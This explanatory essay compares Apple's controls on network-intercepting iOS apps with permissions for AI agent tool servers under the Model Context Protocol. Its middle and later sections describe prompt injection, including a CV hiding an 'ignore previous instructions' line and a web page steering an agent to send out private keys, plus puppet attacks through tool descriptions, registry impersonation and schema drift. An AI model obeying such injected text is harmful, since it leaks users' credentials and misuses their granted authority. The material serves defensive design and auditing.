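# Permissions for AI agent plugins compared with Apple's controls on network-intercepting iOS apps

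## How iOS lets apps handle network traffic and how AI agents get their tools

AI agents are programs in which a language model pursues a goal by using other software to read files, search the web, send messages or run code. Much of this software comes from third parties as plugins. Installing a plugin gives the agent a new ability and may give the plugin's developer access to private data. Someone therefore has to decide what each plugin may do, and some mechanism has to enforce those limits.

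Apple has dealt with a related problem for more than a decade. Since iOS 8, its *Network Extension* framework has let outside developers change parts of how a device handles network connections. Their apps can send a phone's traffic to a distant server, block some connections, or answer the lookups that turn site names into addresses. Such an app could spy on its user, so Apple controls these apps through signed permissions, device restrictions, sandboxes and store rules. Whether similar controls would suit agent plugins depends on how closely the two systems resemble each other.

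### A VPN app on iOS

A virtual private network (VPN) carries a device's traffic over the public internet to a server that passes it on. Employees use VPNs to reach their company's internal systems from home, and travellers to protect their traffic on airport Wi-Fi. iOS has some VPN protocols built in, and developers can support others by writing a packet tunnel. This is one of several kinds of provider, which is third-party code that iOS runs as an extension to handle part of the device's networking. A packet tunnel receives IP packets, the small addressed units in which data crosses a network, and sends them to a server.

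The developer first declares in Xcode, Apple's programming tool, that the app needs the Network Extension capability, and Xcode records this in an entitlements file. Apple's *Entitlements* defines an entitlement as a right or privilege that gives a program particular capabilities. Each entitlement is a key paired with a value. Apple's reference page for packet tunnels, *NEPacketTunnelProvider*, lists the key `com.apple.developer.networking.networkextension` as a requirement. The developer must also enable this entitlement for the app's identifier in their Apple developer account. Since November 2016, any developer has been able to do so without applying for approval, according to Apple's *Network Extension Framework Entitlements*.

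Except on the Mac, Apple's platforms run third-party code only with Apple's authorisation, which takes the form of a file signed by Apple called a provisioning profile. According to Apple's technical note *TN3125*, the profile specifies who may sign the code, which apps they may sign, on which devices and until what date those apps may run, and which entitlements the apps may claim. An app claims its entitlements in its code signature, and every claim must appear on the profile's allowlist. The allowlist may also include entitlements that the app never claims, so an auditor who wants to know what an app can do has to check the signature as well as the profile.

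The code signature is a cryptographic seal that the developer puts on the finished app with a certificate from Apple. Changing the code or the entitlements afterwards breaks the seal. iOS requires a valid signature on all executable code, as Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS* explains. Apple verifies each developer's real-world identity before issuing the certificate. When developers test an app on their own phones, the phone checks Apple's signature on the profile and then compares the app with the profile. For the App Store, Apple makes that comparison when the developer submits the app, and then re-signs the app. The copy that a customer downloads contains no profile, although a profile authorised the app earlier.

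The installed app still cannot handle any network traffic. It must first create a VPN configuration and save it to the system's preferences (kean.blog, a developer's blog, has sample code). iOS then asks the user to allow the configuration. Proton VPN's *Allowing VPN configurations on your iPhone or iPad* warns customers that the app will not work until they tap Allow.

When the user turns the VPN on, iOS launches the extension, finds the provider through an entry in the extension's information file, and calls its `startTunnel` method. The provider supplies settings for a virtual network interface, including an address, DNS servers, and which destinations' packets should enter the tunnel and which should stay out. iOS then diverts every packet with a matching destination to the provider, which wraps it in the VPN's own protocol and sends it to the tunnel server. The provider also unwraps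 the packets that the server sends back and injects them into the device's networking.

A valid signature that contains the entitlement shows only that an identified developer claimed the power for this build of the app, that Apple permitted the claim, and that nobody has changed the code since. It does not show that the user agreed. Apple's example is HomeKit, its home automation system, where an app needs both the entitlement and the user's explicit consent. The entitlement also does not show what a provider does with the packets. A VPN company that keeps no records of its customers' traffic would use the same key with the same value as a company that sells such records. Apple reviews apps before they enter the store to help ensure that they generally work as described, but the tunnel server runs on another machine, which no signature on the phone covers.

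### A request to an AI agent

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent as software that reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its environment. The program that runs this loop, such as Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, is the agent host. It holds the tools and carries out the tool calls. Some tools come with the host, and others come from tool servers, which are third-party programs that offer tools to any host that connects.

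Most of this traffic between hosts and tool servers follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software development kits. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so the figure doesn't show the number of users, but it gives an idea of how much software depends on the standard.

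The host runs a separate client, or connector, for each tool server. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, each server receives only the information it needs, and no server should be able to see into another.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to write documentation for a folder of source code. The host has two tool servers, one offering `read-file` and `write-file` and the other offering `web-fetch`, which retrieves web pages. The host first sends each server a `tools/list` message. Each server replies with the name of every tool it offers, a description in ordinary language and a formal definition of the tool's inputs. *Tools* (2026), part of the current Model Context Protocol specification, gives the example of `get_weather`, which gets the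 current weather for a location and requires one input, a city name or zip code. The host passes the list of tools to the model together with the user's request.

The model cannot open a file itself, so it outputs a structured request to call `read-file` on a certain path. The host sends the request to the server as a `tools/call` message. The server runs its code and returns a result, typically text, which the host adds to the model's context, the material the model uses to produce its next output. The model may then request `web-fetch` to look up a library that the source code uses, and the host adds that page to the context too. The loop continues until the model has called `write-file` and reported to the user, or until the host stops it because of a timeout or too many calls.

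The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its context. It also recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. The protocol does not mandate any particular way of involving the user, so each host's developer decides whether and how to offer that option.

A tool server can run on the user's own computer or somewhere on the internet. The messages look much the same in both cases, but the risks differ. The host usually starts a local server as a subprocess, and Bühler and colleagues point out that many local servers therefore inherit the host's operating system privileges, with no isolation. These are commonly the user's own privileges, so a faulty or malicious server could read the user's private keys. Bühler and colleagues reproduce code from a supposed Google Maps server that replaces Google's address with another,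 which is written in character codes so that a casual reader would miss it. The protocol has no mechanism of its own to keep such a program away from the user's files. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends, but does not require, that hosts run local servers in a sandbox with minimal default privileges.

A remote server has no such direct access to the user's disk. It receives the inputs the model supplies and can use any online accounts the user has connected to it, which may still give it access to a great deal, such as a whole mailbox. Its operator can also change the server's code at any time without changing anything on the user's computer.

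### Matching the parts

| Role | On iOS | In an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Controls access and passes data along | The operating system | The agent host |
| Third-party code | An app and its provider | A tool server |
| What passes through | Network traffic | The text and data the agent handles |
| Chooses the next action from what it has read | No counterpart | The model |

iOS and an AI agent's host both stand between third-party code and the things a user wants to protect. MCP's design makes the host responsible for controlling connections, obtaining consent and enforcing security policy, but the host has less control than iOS does. The core of iOS runs beneath every app and controls which code can run. An agent host is usually an ordinary program, and if it starts a local server without a sandbox, the server runs with the same privileges as the host. The host can then refuse to pass on a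 tool call, but it cannot stop the server from opening a file directly.

Local tool servers resemble iOS apps more closely than remote ones do, because their code runs on the user's device. However, they have no equivalent of an app's signed identity. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, server names need not be unique, and hosts should not rely on them to tell servers apart. A remote tool server is more like the machine at the far end of a VPN. Apple's signature does not cover that machine either, so VPN apps on iOS have the same gap.

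Network traffic and an agent's text raise a similar privacy concern, because in both cases a third party handles data that may be sensitive. But the text a tool returns also affects what the agent does next, because it goes into the context from which the model produces its next tool call. iOS selects packets for the tunnel by their destination, and the contents of one packet don't affect where iOS sends the next.

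That is why the model has no counterpart on the iOS side. A VPN provider does what its developer programmed it to do, and iOS applies routing rules that exist before the packet arrives. In the documentation example, nobody wrote a rule that `web-fetch` should follow `read-file`. The model chose the tool and filled in the address based on everything in its context: the user's request, the tool descriptions, the source code and the web pages. This makes agents useful for tasks that no one has programmed in advance, but it also gives anyone whose text reaches the context some influence over which tools the agent uses, and on what.

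### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts text in material an agent reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

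SQL injection is an older attack of this kind, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. David C argues that current language models have no equivalent fix, because a model processes its whole context as one sequence and predicts what comes next. Training can make a model favour its user's instructions over text that resembles instructions, but it does not create a boundary between the two. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and wants designers to limit the damage instead.

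Suppose one of the web pages in the documentation task contains a hidden instruction to read the user's private keys and then fetch an address with the keys written into it. If the model follows the instruction, `read-file` and `web-fetch` both work as their developers intended, and a stranger gets the keys. Neither tool server is malicious, so a check on the servers' code or their developers' identities would find nothing wrong.

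A malicious tool server can use the same route, because its tool descriptions also enter the context. Bühler and colleagues describe a "puppet attack", in which one server's tool description causes the agent to misuse another server's tool, for instance by changing the address that a `web-fetch` tool retrieves. MCP's rule that servers should not see into one another does not prevent this, because the servers never communicate directly and the model reads text from both in the same context.

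A program tricked into misusing its own authority is called a confused deputy. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy's 1988 account of an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, which translated source code into a form the machine could run, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the billing information was lost.

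Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the person who ran it, but could not specify which one it was using for each file. He proposed replacing file names with capabilities. Apple uses the word differently, but for Hardy a capability is a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. Under this scheme, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user did not have.

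Much like the compiler, an agent that reads web pages for a user holds that user's authority while taking in text from people who have none. (The Model Context Protocol security guidance uses "confused deputy" mainly for a narrower attack, in which someone exploits a stored record of a user's earlier consent to gain access to that user's accounts.) An iOS app can also be a confused deputy if its developer makes the compiler's mistake, but the developer can find and correct the faulty code. A language model has no equivalent line of code to correct, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that a successful injection could do as much harm as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. On that view, anyone who grants an agent both `read-file` and `web-fetch` should ask whether they would willingly give both tools to the author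 of any page the agent might read.

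## Sorting powers by what they can see and change

A request for "access to the network" or "access to my GitHub account" covers both harmless and ruinous acts. Designing permissions therefore starts with dividing a broad power into grades that someone can grant separately. A useful way to compare the grades is by what the third-party code can see, what it can change, and whether it can send what it sees somewhere else.

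### Apple's grades for network providers

Apple's limits on network access depend on the type of provider. Apple's technical note *TN3134*, last revised in August 2025, lists which devices each type may run on. Some may run only on managed devices, which are enrolled in an organisation's device management, or on supervised devices, over which the organisation has stronger control. The *Network Extension and VPN Glossary*, by Quinn, an engineer in Apple's developer support team, describes a supervised device as a managed device that the organisation owns, as opposed to an employee's own phone.

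| Provider | What it sees | Whether it can alter or export traffic | Which iOS devices may run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet tunnel | IP packets from the whole device, or from chosen apps in per-app mode | Both: it can change or drop packets, and it sends them to a remote server | Any device; per-app mode needs a managed device |
| App proxy | The connections of apps that an administrator has chosen | Both, for those apps | Managed devices |
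| Content filter | Connections and the data in them | It can block traffic, and its sandbox is meant to prevent export | Supervised devices; children's devices, for apps that use Screen Time (since iOS 15); managed devices, for chosen apps (since iOS 16) |
| DNS proxy | Lookups of site names | Both, for lookups: it can give false answers or forward the question to a server of its choice | Supervised devices; managed devices, for chosen apps (since iOS 16) |
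| URL filter | No web addresses, because iOS does the checking | It can cause iOS to block a page, and it exports no browsing data | Any device with iOS 26 |

Most websites encrypt their traffic, so a VPN company using a packet tunnel can usually tell which servers a phone contacts, when, and how much data it exchanges with them, but cannot read the pages. Those details can still reveal a good deal about someone's health, religion or job search.

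### Whether restrictions rise with power

If Apple restricted each provider in proportion to the harm it could do, the most powerful ones would run on the fewest devices. Some of the table fits this pattern. Until iOS 16, content filters and DNS proxies for organisations needed a supervised device. Apple now also allows them on devices that are managed but unsupervised, if they cover only chosen apps. The URL filter, which shows the developer no addresses, has no device restriction.

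The packet tunnel is an exception to this sorting. It can send all of a phone's traffic to a stranger's server, yet it runs on any iPhone, while a DNS proxy, which handles only lookups, needs a device managed by an organisation. The rule is also stricter when the tunnel covers less, because per-app mode needs a managed device. Quinn explains that an administrator must use the device management system to link each app to its VPN configuration. That restriction comes from how the feature works, so it doesn't show how dangerous Apple thinks the feature is.

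The device limits make more sense as a test of whom the provider serves, though this is an inference, as the technote does not explain Apple's reasons. A VPN usually serves the person who installs it, while a filter usually serves someone with authority over that person, such as an employer, a school or a parent. The device limits are a way to check that such an authority exists. For the Screen Time exception, Apple requires the device's user to be signed in as an under-18 member of an iCloud family, and a parent or guardian to authorise the filter.

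This leaves out adults who want to block websites on their own phones. In the Apple Developer Forums thread *Accepted Use Case of the Network Extension Entitlement?*, a developer asked whether Apple would allow an app for this. Quinn replied that many developers try to filter with a packet tunnel, mostly because of the strict limits on content filters. He was sympathetic, but said his team does not support this because it causes odd failures and compatibility problems. He would not speak for App Store reviewers.

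Apple's limits have given some developers a reason to seek more power than they need. A developer who only wants to block a list of sites can end up building an app that handles every packet. Anyone who sets permission levels for agent tools can repeat this mistake by making a narrow permission harder to get than a broad one.

The URL filter is a better option because it gives developers the blocking they want without access to the data. Quinn recommended it in the same thread for its lighter restrictions. It may not be easy to ship, though. In February 2026 a developer reported in that thread that Apple's upload system had rejected an app for containing the entitlement value `url-filter-provider`.

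Device limits are also only one of Apple's controls. A packet tunnel still needs its entitlement, the user's permission and, to reach most customers, an App Store listing. Looking at device limits alone would wrongly suggest that Apple considers VPNs harmless.

### Scopes, annotations and toolsets

The service that holds the user's data can limit the access token, the tool server can limit which tools it offers, and the agent host can limit which of those tools the model may call. No single company grades agent tools by what they can see and change.

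OAuth scopes usually set the limits on the token. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give one program access to an account with another service without sharing the password. The service issues an access token, and each scope attached to it names something the holder may do, such as `files:read`. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes OAuth support optional. Local servers that communicate directly with the host process should take their credentials from their environment instead of using OAuth. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) cites research by the security company Knostic that found more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet with no authentication.

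If a server uses scopes, it should name the ones it needs when it first refuses a request. If it names none, the host should request every scope on the server's published list. Model Context Protocol's security guidance explains that hosts are general-purpose programs and typically know too little about a service to choose among its scopes. This works only if the server's developer keeps the published list short. The guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake and warns that an attacker who obtains one token can then use it on unrelated files, databases and administrative functions.

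The guidance recommends starting with low-risk read access and requesting more access when a task requires it. If a token lacks the right scope, the server returns an "insufficient scope" error naming the missing scope, and the host requests a new token. Hosts that follow Model Context Protocol include the scopes they requested earlier in this new request, so that other tasks keep the permissions they need. A token that began with `files:read` therefore tends to gain scopes over time, and the process never removes any.

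The host can also use tool annotations, which are labels that a server's developer attaches to each tool. In a post on their use, Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four that matter for safety:

| Annotation | What it tells the host | If the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | Assume it makes changes |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something, as opposed to only adding | Assume they can |
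| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call is safe | Assume it is not |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside parties or sources | Assume it does |

The defaults are cautious, but many servers provide no annotations, and hosts differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. Hosts most often use annotations to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. A host might run a read-only tool without asking but show a warning before running a destructive one.

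The current specification, dated 28 July 2026, requires hosts to treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, according to Model Context Protocol's page on tools. A malicious server could label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. During the design discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a host could make of a label it could not trust. The project compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each host decide how much weight to give it. Model Context Protocol reports that most hosts treat installing a server as proof of trust, so the rule has little practical effect.

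Developers also declare iOS entitlements, but those declarations limit what an app can do. An app signed without the Network Extension key lacks the power to handle traffic, whereas marking a tool `readOnlyHint: true` does not stop it from making changes. The annotation post advises hosts to use sandboxes or network controls for anything that needs a guarantee. Several open proposals would add richer annotations, including labels for sensitive data and untrusted content, but these would still be statements by the server's developer unless something else enforced them.

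The server can also offer fewer tools. A toolset is a group of related tools that a user can turn on or off together, and a read-only mode leaves out every tool that makes changes. Unlike annotating a tool, leaving it out prevents the model from using it, provided the server's developer has sorted the tools correctly. According to figures from Model Context Protocol, about 17% of users of GitHub's tool server turn on its read-only mode.

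### Labelling issues with GitHub's tool server

GitHub stores the source code of software projects. Each project has issues, which are bug reports or feature requests, and pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Triage means sorting new issues, for instance by labelling each one as a bug or a question. This job suits an agent and requires very little power.

GitHub (2026) lists 83 tools in the documentation for version 1.4.0 (June 2026) of its official tool server, counting only the copy that users run themselves. The copy that GitHub hosts has four more, and later versions may differ. Going by their descriptions, 53 of the 83 tools only read and 30 can change something. At least seven of those 30 can delete something: a file, a label, a discussion comment, a project item, a pull request review or one of two kinds of notification subscription.

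These groups are rough. The reading tools include one that retrieves alerts about passwords and keys that GitHub has found in a project's code. The writing tools range from `star_repository`, which bookmarks a project, to `merge_pull_request`, which can put a stranger's code into a product. Merging deletes nothing, so sorting tools by whether they delete something would rank it below removing a label.

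Sorting powers by reading, writing and deleting also leaves out exporting data, the power that makes a packet tunnel so powerful. The tool `create_gist` puts text on a GitHub page and can make the page public. It could publish a company's private code, but `destructiveHint` would not flag it because it only adds something. The closest annotation is `openWorldHint`, but that covers tools that read from outside as well as tools that send data out.

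The server's settings allow very different grants:

| Grant | Tools | Tools that can change something | Tools that can delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every toolset | 83 | 30 | 7 |
| Default toolsets | 41 | 16 | 2 |
| Every toolset in read-only mode | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Four tools for labelling issues | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The four tools are `list_issues`, `issue_read`, `list_label` and `issue_write`. Read-only mode would be safer in one respect, but the agent could then only suggest labels for a person to apply. It would also give the agent 50 reading tools that the job does not require. Users have been able to turn on single tools since late 2025, and GitHub (2025) shows how to combine them with whole toolsets. Unneeded tools are a risk even when nobody attacks the agent. Errico and colleagues warn that agents may use a high-privilege tool where a lower-privilege one would do.

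Even the grant of four tools is too broad, because `issue_write` can also open issues, rewrite them, assign them to people and close them. In October 2025, GitHub (2025) combined the separate tools for creating and updating issues into this one. The model has to read every tool's description, so a shorter list gives it less text to process and makes choosing a tool easier. GitHub (2026) saved about 23,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes, by merging its project management tools. But since the issue tools were merged, a user can no longer allow updates and forbid new issues by choosing which tools to grant.

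In *OSS granular PRs and issues toolsets*, mattdholloway (2026), a contributor to the server, proposed a return to narrower tools. Users could turn on 11 single-purpose issue tools, including `update_issue_labels`, through an optional setting. An agent given `update_issue_labels` instead of `issue_write` could change an issue's labels but nothing else about it.

Cutting the list from 83 tools to four still leaves a token that would work with 69 of the original tools. All four labelling tools require a scope called `repo`, as would the proposed single-purpose tools. According to the server's documentation, 66 of the 83 tools accept `repo`, including `delete_file` and `merge_pull_request`, and three more need no scope. The model cannot call the missing tools through the server, but a thief who copied the token could use all its authority, and so could an agent with permission to run commands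 on the computer where the user keeps it.

GitHub's fine-grained tokens solve most of this problem. A user can restrict one to chosen repositories and give it separate permissions for issues and for code. The smallest practical grant is therefore the four tools and a fine-grained token that can read and write issues in a single repository. The writing tool among the four is `update_issue_labels`, if it is available.

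An auditor should check both the token and the tool list, because either can mislead. With an older "classic" token, the server hides tools that the token's scopes do not allow. With a fine-grained token, GitHub shows every tool and relies on its main service to refuse forbidden calls, so `delete_file` may appear on the model's list even though any call to it would fail.

GitHub also restricts what an agent can read based on who wrote it. In lockdown mode, the server checks whether the author of an issue in a public repository has permission to change that repository's code. If not, `issue_read` returns an error instead of the issue. This blocks many instructions from strangers, but strangers also write many of a public project's bug reports, so an agent assigned to sort those reports could not read many of them. The documentation does not include `list_issues` or `search_issues` in its list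 of affected tools.

### Why a scope seldom names a purpose

The user in this example wants the agent to label new bug reports. Even the fine-grained token only limits its holder to reading and writing issues in a particular repository, so it would also let the agent close every complaint about a competitor's product or relabel a serious security flaw as a question.

Part of the reason is that the check takes place at GitHub. GitHub can see which account a token belongs to, which operation the request names and which repository it concerns. The user's reason for the request is in the conversation with the agent, which GitHub does not receive. The host could send a statement of purpose with each call, but GitHub would have to trust the host to be accurate. If the model wrote the statement, any text that had misled the model could also influence what it wrote.

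Scopes also have to serve many programs. A service's developers define them before knowing what any particular user will ask for, and they can list the service's operations far more easily than people's reasons for using them. Broad scopes make the problem worse. According to the Model Context Protocol, a single all-purpose scope hides what the user intended by each operation, so the records are of little help to someone investigating later.

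This gap widens over time. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the MCP project, notes that OAuth systems often assume fairly short interactions, whereas an agent's task may run for a long time and need more privileges along the way. WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in software, gives the example of an agent that calls `delete_production_database` with an `admin:write` scope that the user granted three hours earlier. The request goes ahead because the token is valid and the scope is sufficient, although nothing in the token shows whether the user intended to delete anything.

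Apple's entitlements do not name a purpose either, but its provider types come closer to doing so. A content filter is for allowing or blocking traffic, and a URL filter cannot do much except block pages on a list. Apple limits what each type of provider can do to fit its purpose, so nobody has to judge the developer's intentions each time the code runs.

Single-purpose agent tools apply the same idea. An agent whose only write tool is `update_issue_labels` cannot rewrite an issue, whatever it has read. It could still choose the wrong label, and GitHub projects can set up workflows that start automatically when someone applies a particular label. An auditor would need to know what the project's labels trigger before granting even this tool.

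## Deciding which developers may hold a power

However narrow a permission is, someone has to decide which developers may use it. A gatekeeper can examine each developer before granting it, or open it to everyone and check the finished software. Apple has used both approaches with network providers.

### Apple's approval before and after 2016

Some developers still believe that Apple must approve each use of a network provider. One developer, who was building a Mac app to block gambling sites for people in recovery, wrote on Apple's developer forums that they had asked Apple for a content-filter entitlement and waited nine days without a reply. Quinn, an Apple support engineer, answered that the entitlement the developer had named does not exist and that the real one is available to any paid developer team. He presumed that a language model had misled the developer.

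Quinn called the real entitlement "restricted but not managed", meaning that an Apple-signed provisioning profile must authorise it, but the developer does not have to ask Apple for it.

When Apple introduced providers in 2015, developers had to apply for a managed capability to use them. In November 2016, Apple dropped that requirement for every provider type that then existed and told developers with pending requests to consider them cancelled. iOS itself did not change, so the limits on which devices could run each provider stayed in place. A profile generated under the new process has an allowlist entry for every supported provider type, so a VPN developer's profile also authorises a content filter.

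Some related capabilities still need Apple's approval:

| Capability | Must Apple approve it? |
|---|---|
| Packet tunnel, app proxy, content filter or DNS proxy | No |
| URL filter | Not for the entitlement, but a released app needs an approved relay connection |
| App push provider, for notifications over a local network | Yes |
| Hotspot Helper, which helps a user sign in to public Wi-Fi | Yes, before development starts |
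| Family Controls, which a content filter on a child's device needs | Yes, before submission to the App Store |
| Access to VPN credentials from an administrator's configuration profile | Yes |

This list does not rank powers by the harm they could do. A developer must ask Apple for permission to help people sign in to hotel Wi-Fi, but not to send all of a phone's traffic to a remote server.

The URL filter has an extra step because its lookups pass through a relay on their way to the developer's server. In *NEFilterDataProvider activation on consumer iOS*, Quinn explained that any paid team can build and test a URL filter without approval. To release one, the developer must apply for access to the relay, and their servers must already be running when they apply. The approval process includes a check that the servers work. This tests the developer's engineering and would not necessarily reveal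 which sites the filter blocks or why.

### App Review and the "approved providers"

Apple no longer requires advance approval for most providers, so its main checks on developers are its signing system and App Review. Signing ties an app to a developer whose identity Apple has verified. In App Review, Apple's staff check apps submitted to the store against published rules.

Several rules in Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) apply to network providers. Apps should use each framework for its intended purpose and may not contain hidden features. Guideline 5.4 requires VPN apps to use Apple's `NEVPNManager` programming interface and to come from developers enrolled as organisations. These developers must also supply licence details in any territory that requires a VPN licence. The guideline also restricts what VPN companies do with data, and Apple can remove developers who break it.

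An individual can enable the packet tunnel entitlement, write a VPN app and run it on their own phone, but cannot offer it in the App Store, because guideline 5.4 requires developers of VPN apps to enrol as organisations. The rule also covers apps distributed outside the store in the European Union, which Apple checks through a process called notarisation. Apple gives no reason for the rule in the guideline. Enrolment gives Apple and its customers a legal entity to hold responsible, but it is weak evidence that a company will treat customers' traffic well.

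The guideline then makes an exception for parental control, content blocking and security apps "from approved providers", which may also use the VPN interface. "Providers" here means companies, not the extensions that iOS runs. The exception is hard to interpret because the guidelines do not define an approved provider or explain how to become one.

A developer who wanted to help adults block pornography on their own phones asked about this in a forum thread called *Guideline 5.4*. The app would inspect traffic on the phone and not send it anywhere. A respondent, not identified as Apple staff, replied that the term has no definition, application form or entitlement, and that App Review decides when it receives the app. The respondent thought the requirement to enrol as an organisation would probably apply in practice, because a packet tunnel installs a VPN configuration and iOS shows the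 VPN badge. Another developer asked App Review much the same question in *App Review eligibility and account requirement for local domain blocking using NEPacketTunnelProvider*, which had no answer as of July 2026.

When criteria are unclear, finding out whether a product is acceptable is expensive, because the developer has to build it first. App Review can also reject a VPN app for reasons unrelated to how it handles traffic. In *Custom-built VPN app repeatedly rejected under 4.3(a), now 5.6*, a developer reported that Apple had found their app too similar to other developers' apps. The developer maintained that they had designed it themselves with an AI coding assistant and had not bought a template.

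The February 2026 version of Apple's *App Review Guidelines* kept the wording on approved providers. ConductAtlas, an independent monitoring service, reports in *VPN apps must not violate local laws* that Apple revised the guidelines again on 16 October 2026, so an auditor should check the current text.

### What Apple discourages and what iOS blocks

A rule in Apple's documentation, a decision by App Review and a restriction enforced by iOS have very different effects. Two ways of blocking websites on an adult's own iPhone show the difference.

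The first is a content filter. The developer who asked Quinn about activating one had built a gambling blocker that Apple had approved for the App Store, but its main feature did not work for customers. When the developer installed a test version directly from Xcode, iOS asked for the user's permission and registered the filter. In the released version, iOS refused and logged an error saying that a production app could set up a content filter only through a configuration profile, a file of device settings. The developer then tried a profile, but iOS rejected it because the phone was not under device management. Quinn replied that these limits are deliberate.

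The second is a packet tunnel that examines traffic on the phone and never sends it to a VPN server. Apple's support team discourages this, but iOS does not block it in the same way. In *Supported architecture and organization requirement for an on-device iOS domain blocker*, Quinn told another developer that there was no supported way to build their app if a URL filter did not suit it. He said they could still ship it if App Review agreed, but his team would not help them build it or fix it later.

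Quinn has seen developers use several techniques to run a tunnel without a server. In *NEPacketTunnelProvider for local device wide bandwidth pacing without a remote VPN server*, which concerned an app that deliberately slows a phone's connection, he described a provider that rebuilds whole connections from the packets and forwards them itself. Other techniques depend on undocumented parts of iOS, and he warned that such code has broken before.

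| Question | Content filter on an adult's unmanaged iPhone | Packet tunnel as a local filter |
|---|---|---|
| Can any paid developer enable the entitlement? | Yes | Yes |
| Does Apple's support team support it? | No | No |
| Will App Review accept it? | It accepted the gambling blocker | It decides at submission |
| Does iOS block it in a released app? | Yes | No |

Only the last row describes a technical barrier. A tunnel could recover some of what Apple designed the URL filter to hide. *Using URL Filter + Packet Tunnel Provider for blocked URL statistics* describes a developer who wanted to run the two together to count the sites that the filter blocked. Apple has a reporting feature for this, but it works only on supervised devices. Quinn took this as a sign that the goal conflicts with Apple's privacy aims for ordinary users. His team considers this use of a tunnel a misuse, but the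 tunnel entitlement needs no separate approval.

An auditor of agent tools also has to distinguish between having a rule and enforcing it. A directory may prohibit tools that collect private data, but that rule protects the user only if someone checks the tools or the host can block them.

### Where users find tool servers

Agent tools have no gatekeeper equivalent to Apple. A user typically adds a tool server by editing a configuration file. The file gives the command that starts a local server, while a remote server may need only a web address. The server does not have to be listed in any directory, so a directory cannot prevent people from running a server by rejecting it.

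Existing directories check different things. The Model Context Protocol project's registry ties a server's name to a GitHub account or web domain that the publisher controls, which makes impersonation harder but does not establish that the code is safe. Anthropic and OpenAI review the connectors and apps in their directories, which is closer to what Apple does, and OpenAI also verifies the identity of whoever submits an app. But a reviewer can only test how a remote server behaves at the time of review, because the code runs on a machine the developer controls and no signature would reveal later changes to it.

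Many other registries are open to almost any developer. Li and Gao (2025) examined six of them in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*. npm, a general store for JavaScript packages, and Smithery, which is specific to MCP, are centralised, meaning that they store the servers' files themselves. The other four, mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP, mainly keep an index of names, descriptions and links, while the code is stored elsewhere, often on GitHub.

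Li and Gao found that weak vetting and weak ownership checks let attackers into these registries in several ways:

- An attacker can submit a server under a misleading name, such as `github-mcp` in place of `github`.
- Setup examples on mcp.so can expose a server owner's access token. Anyone who copies the token may be able to change a server that users already trust.
- A registry may keep linking to an account name that its owner has given up. If an attacker claims the old name, the link leads to the attacker's code.

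In the last two cases the original developer may have been honest. A check on who submitted the server would have given the right result at the time, which is why Li and Gao criticise registries for not continuing to validate ownership. Apple's signatures protect better here, because controlling a web address does not let someone sign an app as its developer.

### Counting vulnerable servers

Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from the six registries. They built MCPInspect, a program that screens a server before a user connects it to a host. It checks whether the server's links still work, looks for misleading text in the tool descriptions and searches the code for exploitable flaws. It identified 833 servers with exploitable vulnerabilities and 18 with suspicious or vulnerable descriptions among those from the four decentralised registries.

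The 67,057 servers include those from npm and Smithery, so these figures do not give a rate for the whole collection. They also do not show that 833 developers meant harm, because a server may be vulnerable through a developer's mistake, such as passing a model's text directly into a database command. The 18 suspicious descriptions are closer to a count of malicious servers, but they include some that are merely vulnerable.

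Descriptions are hard to screen because the dangerous part can be ordinary language. A sentence telling the model to read a credentials file before using a tool contains no faulty code, and Li and Gao point out that ordinary code analysis does not cover such text. The problem is worse in open marketplaces for skills, which are written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Because a skill's text is supposed to steer the model, a reviewer has to judge whether the instructions fit the skill's stated purpose.

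A code search can also miss anything the server's operator has not published. The code a remote server runs may differ from the code on GitHub.

### Changes after approval

A developer who changes an iOS app must sign the new version and submit it to Apple again. The App Review rules require developers to describe new features to reviewers in specific terms, and they forbid apps from downloading code that adds or changes features. Apple lets bug fixes for existing apps through despite guideline violations, unless there is a legal or safety issue. These requirements do not cover the server that a VPN app connects to.

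Almost all of a remote tool runs on its operator's server, so the operator can change what the tool does without changing its name or description. The operator can also change the description, which alters what the model reads. In an attack known as schema drift, a server first presents harmless tool definitions, which pass the host's checks, and later changes them. For example, a tool that asked for a city name might start asking for the user's home address.

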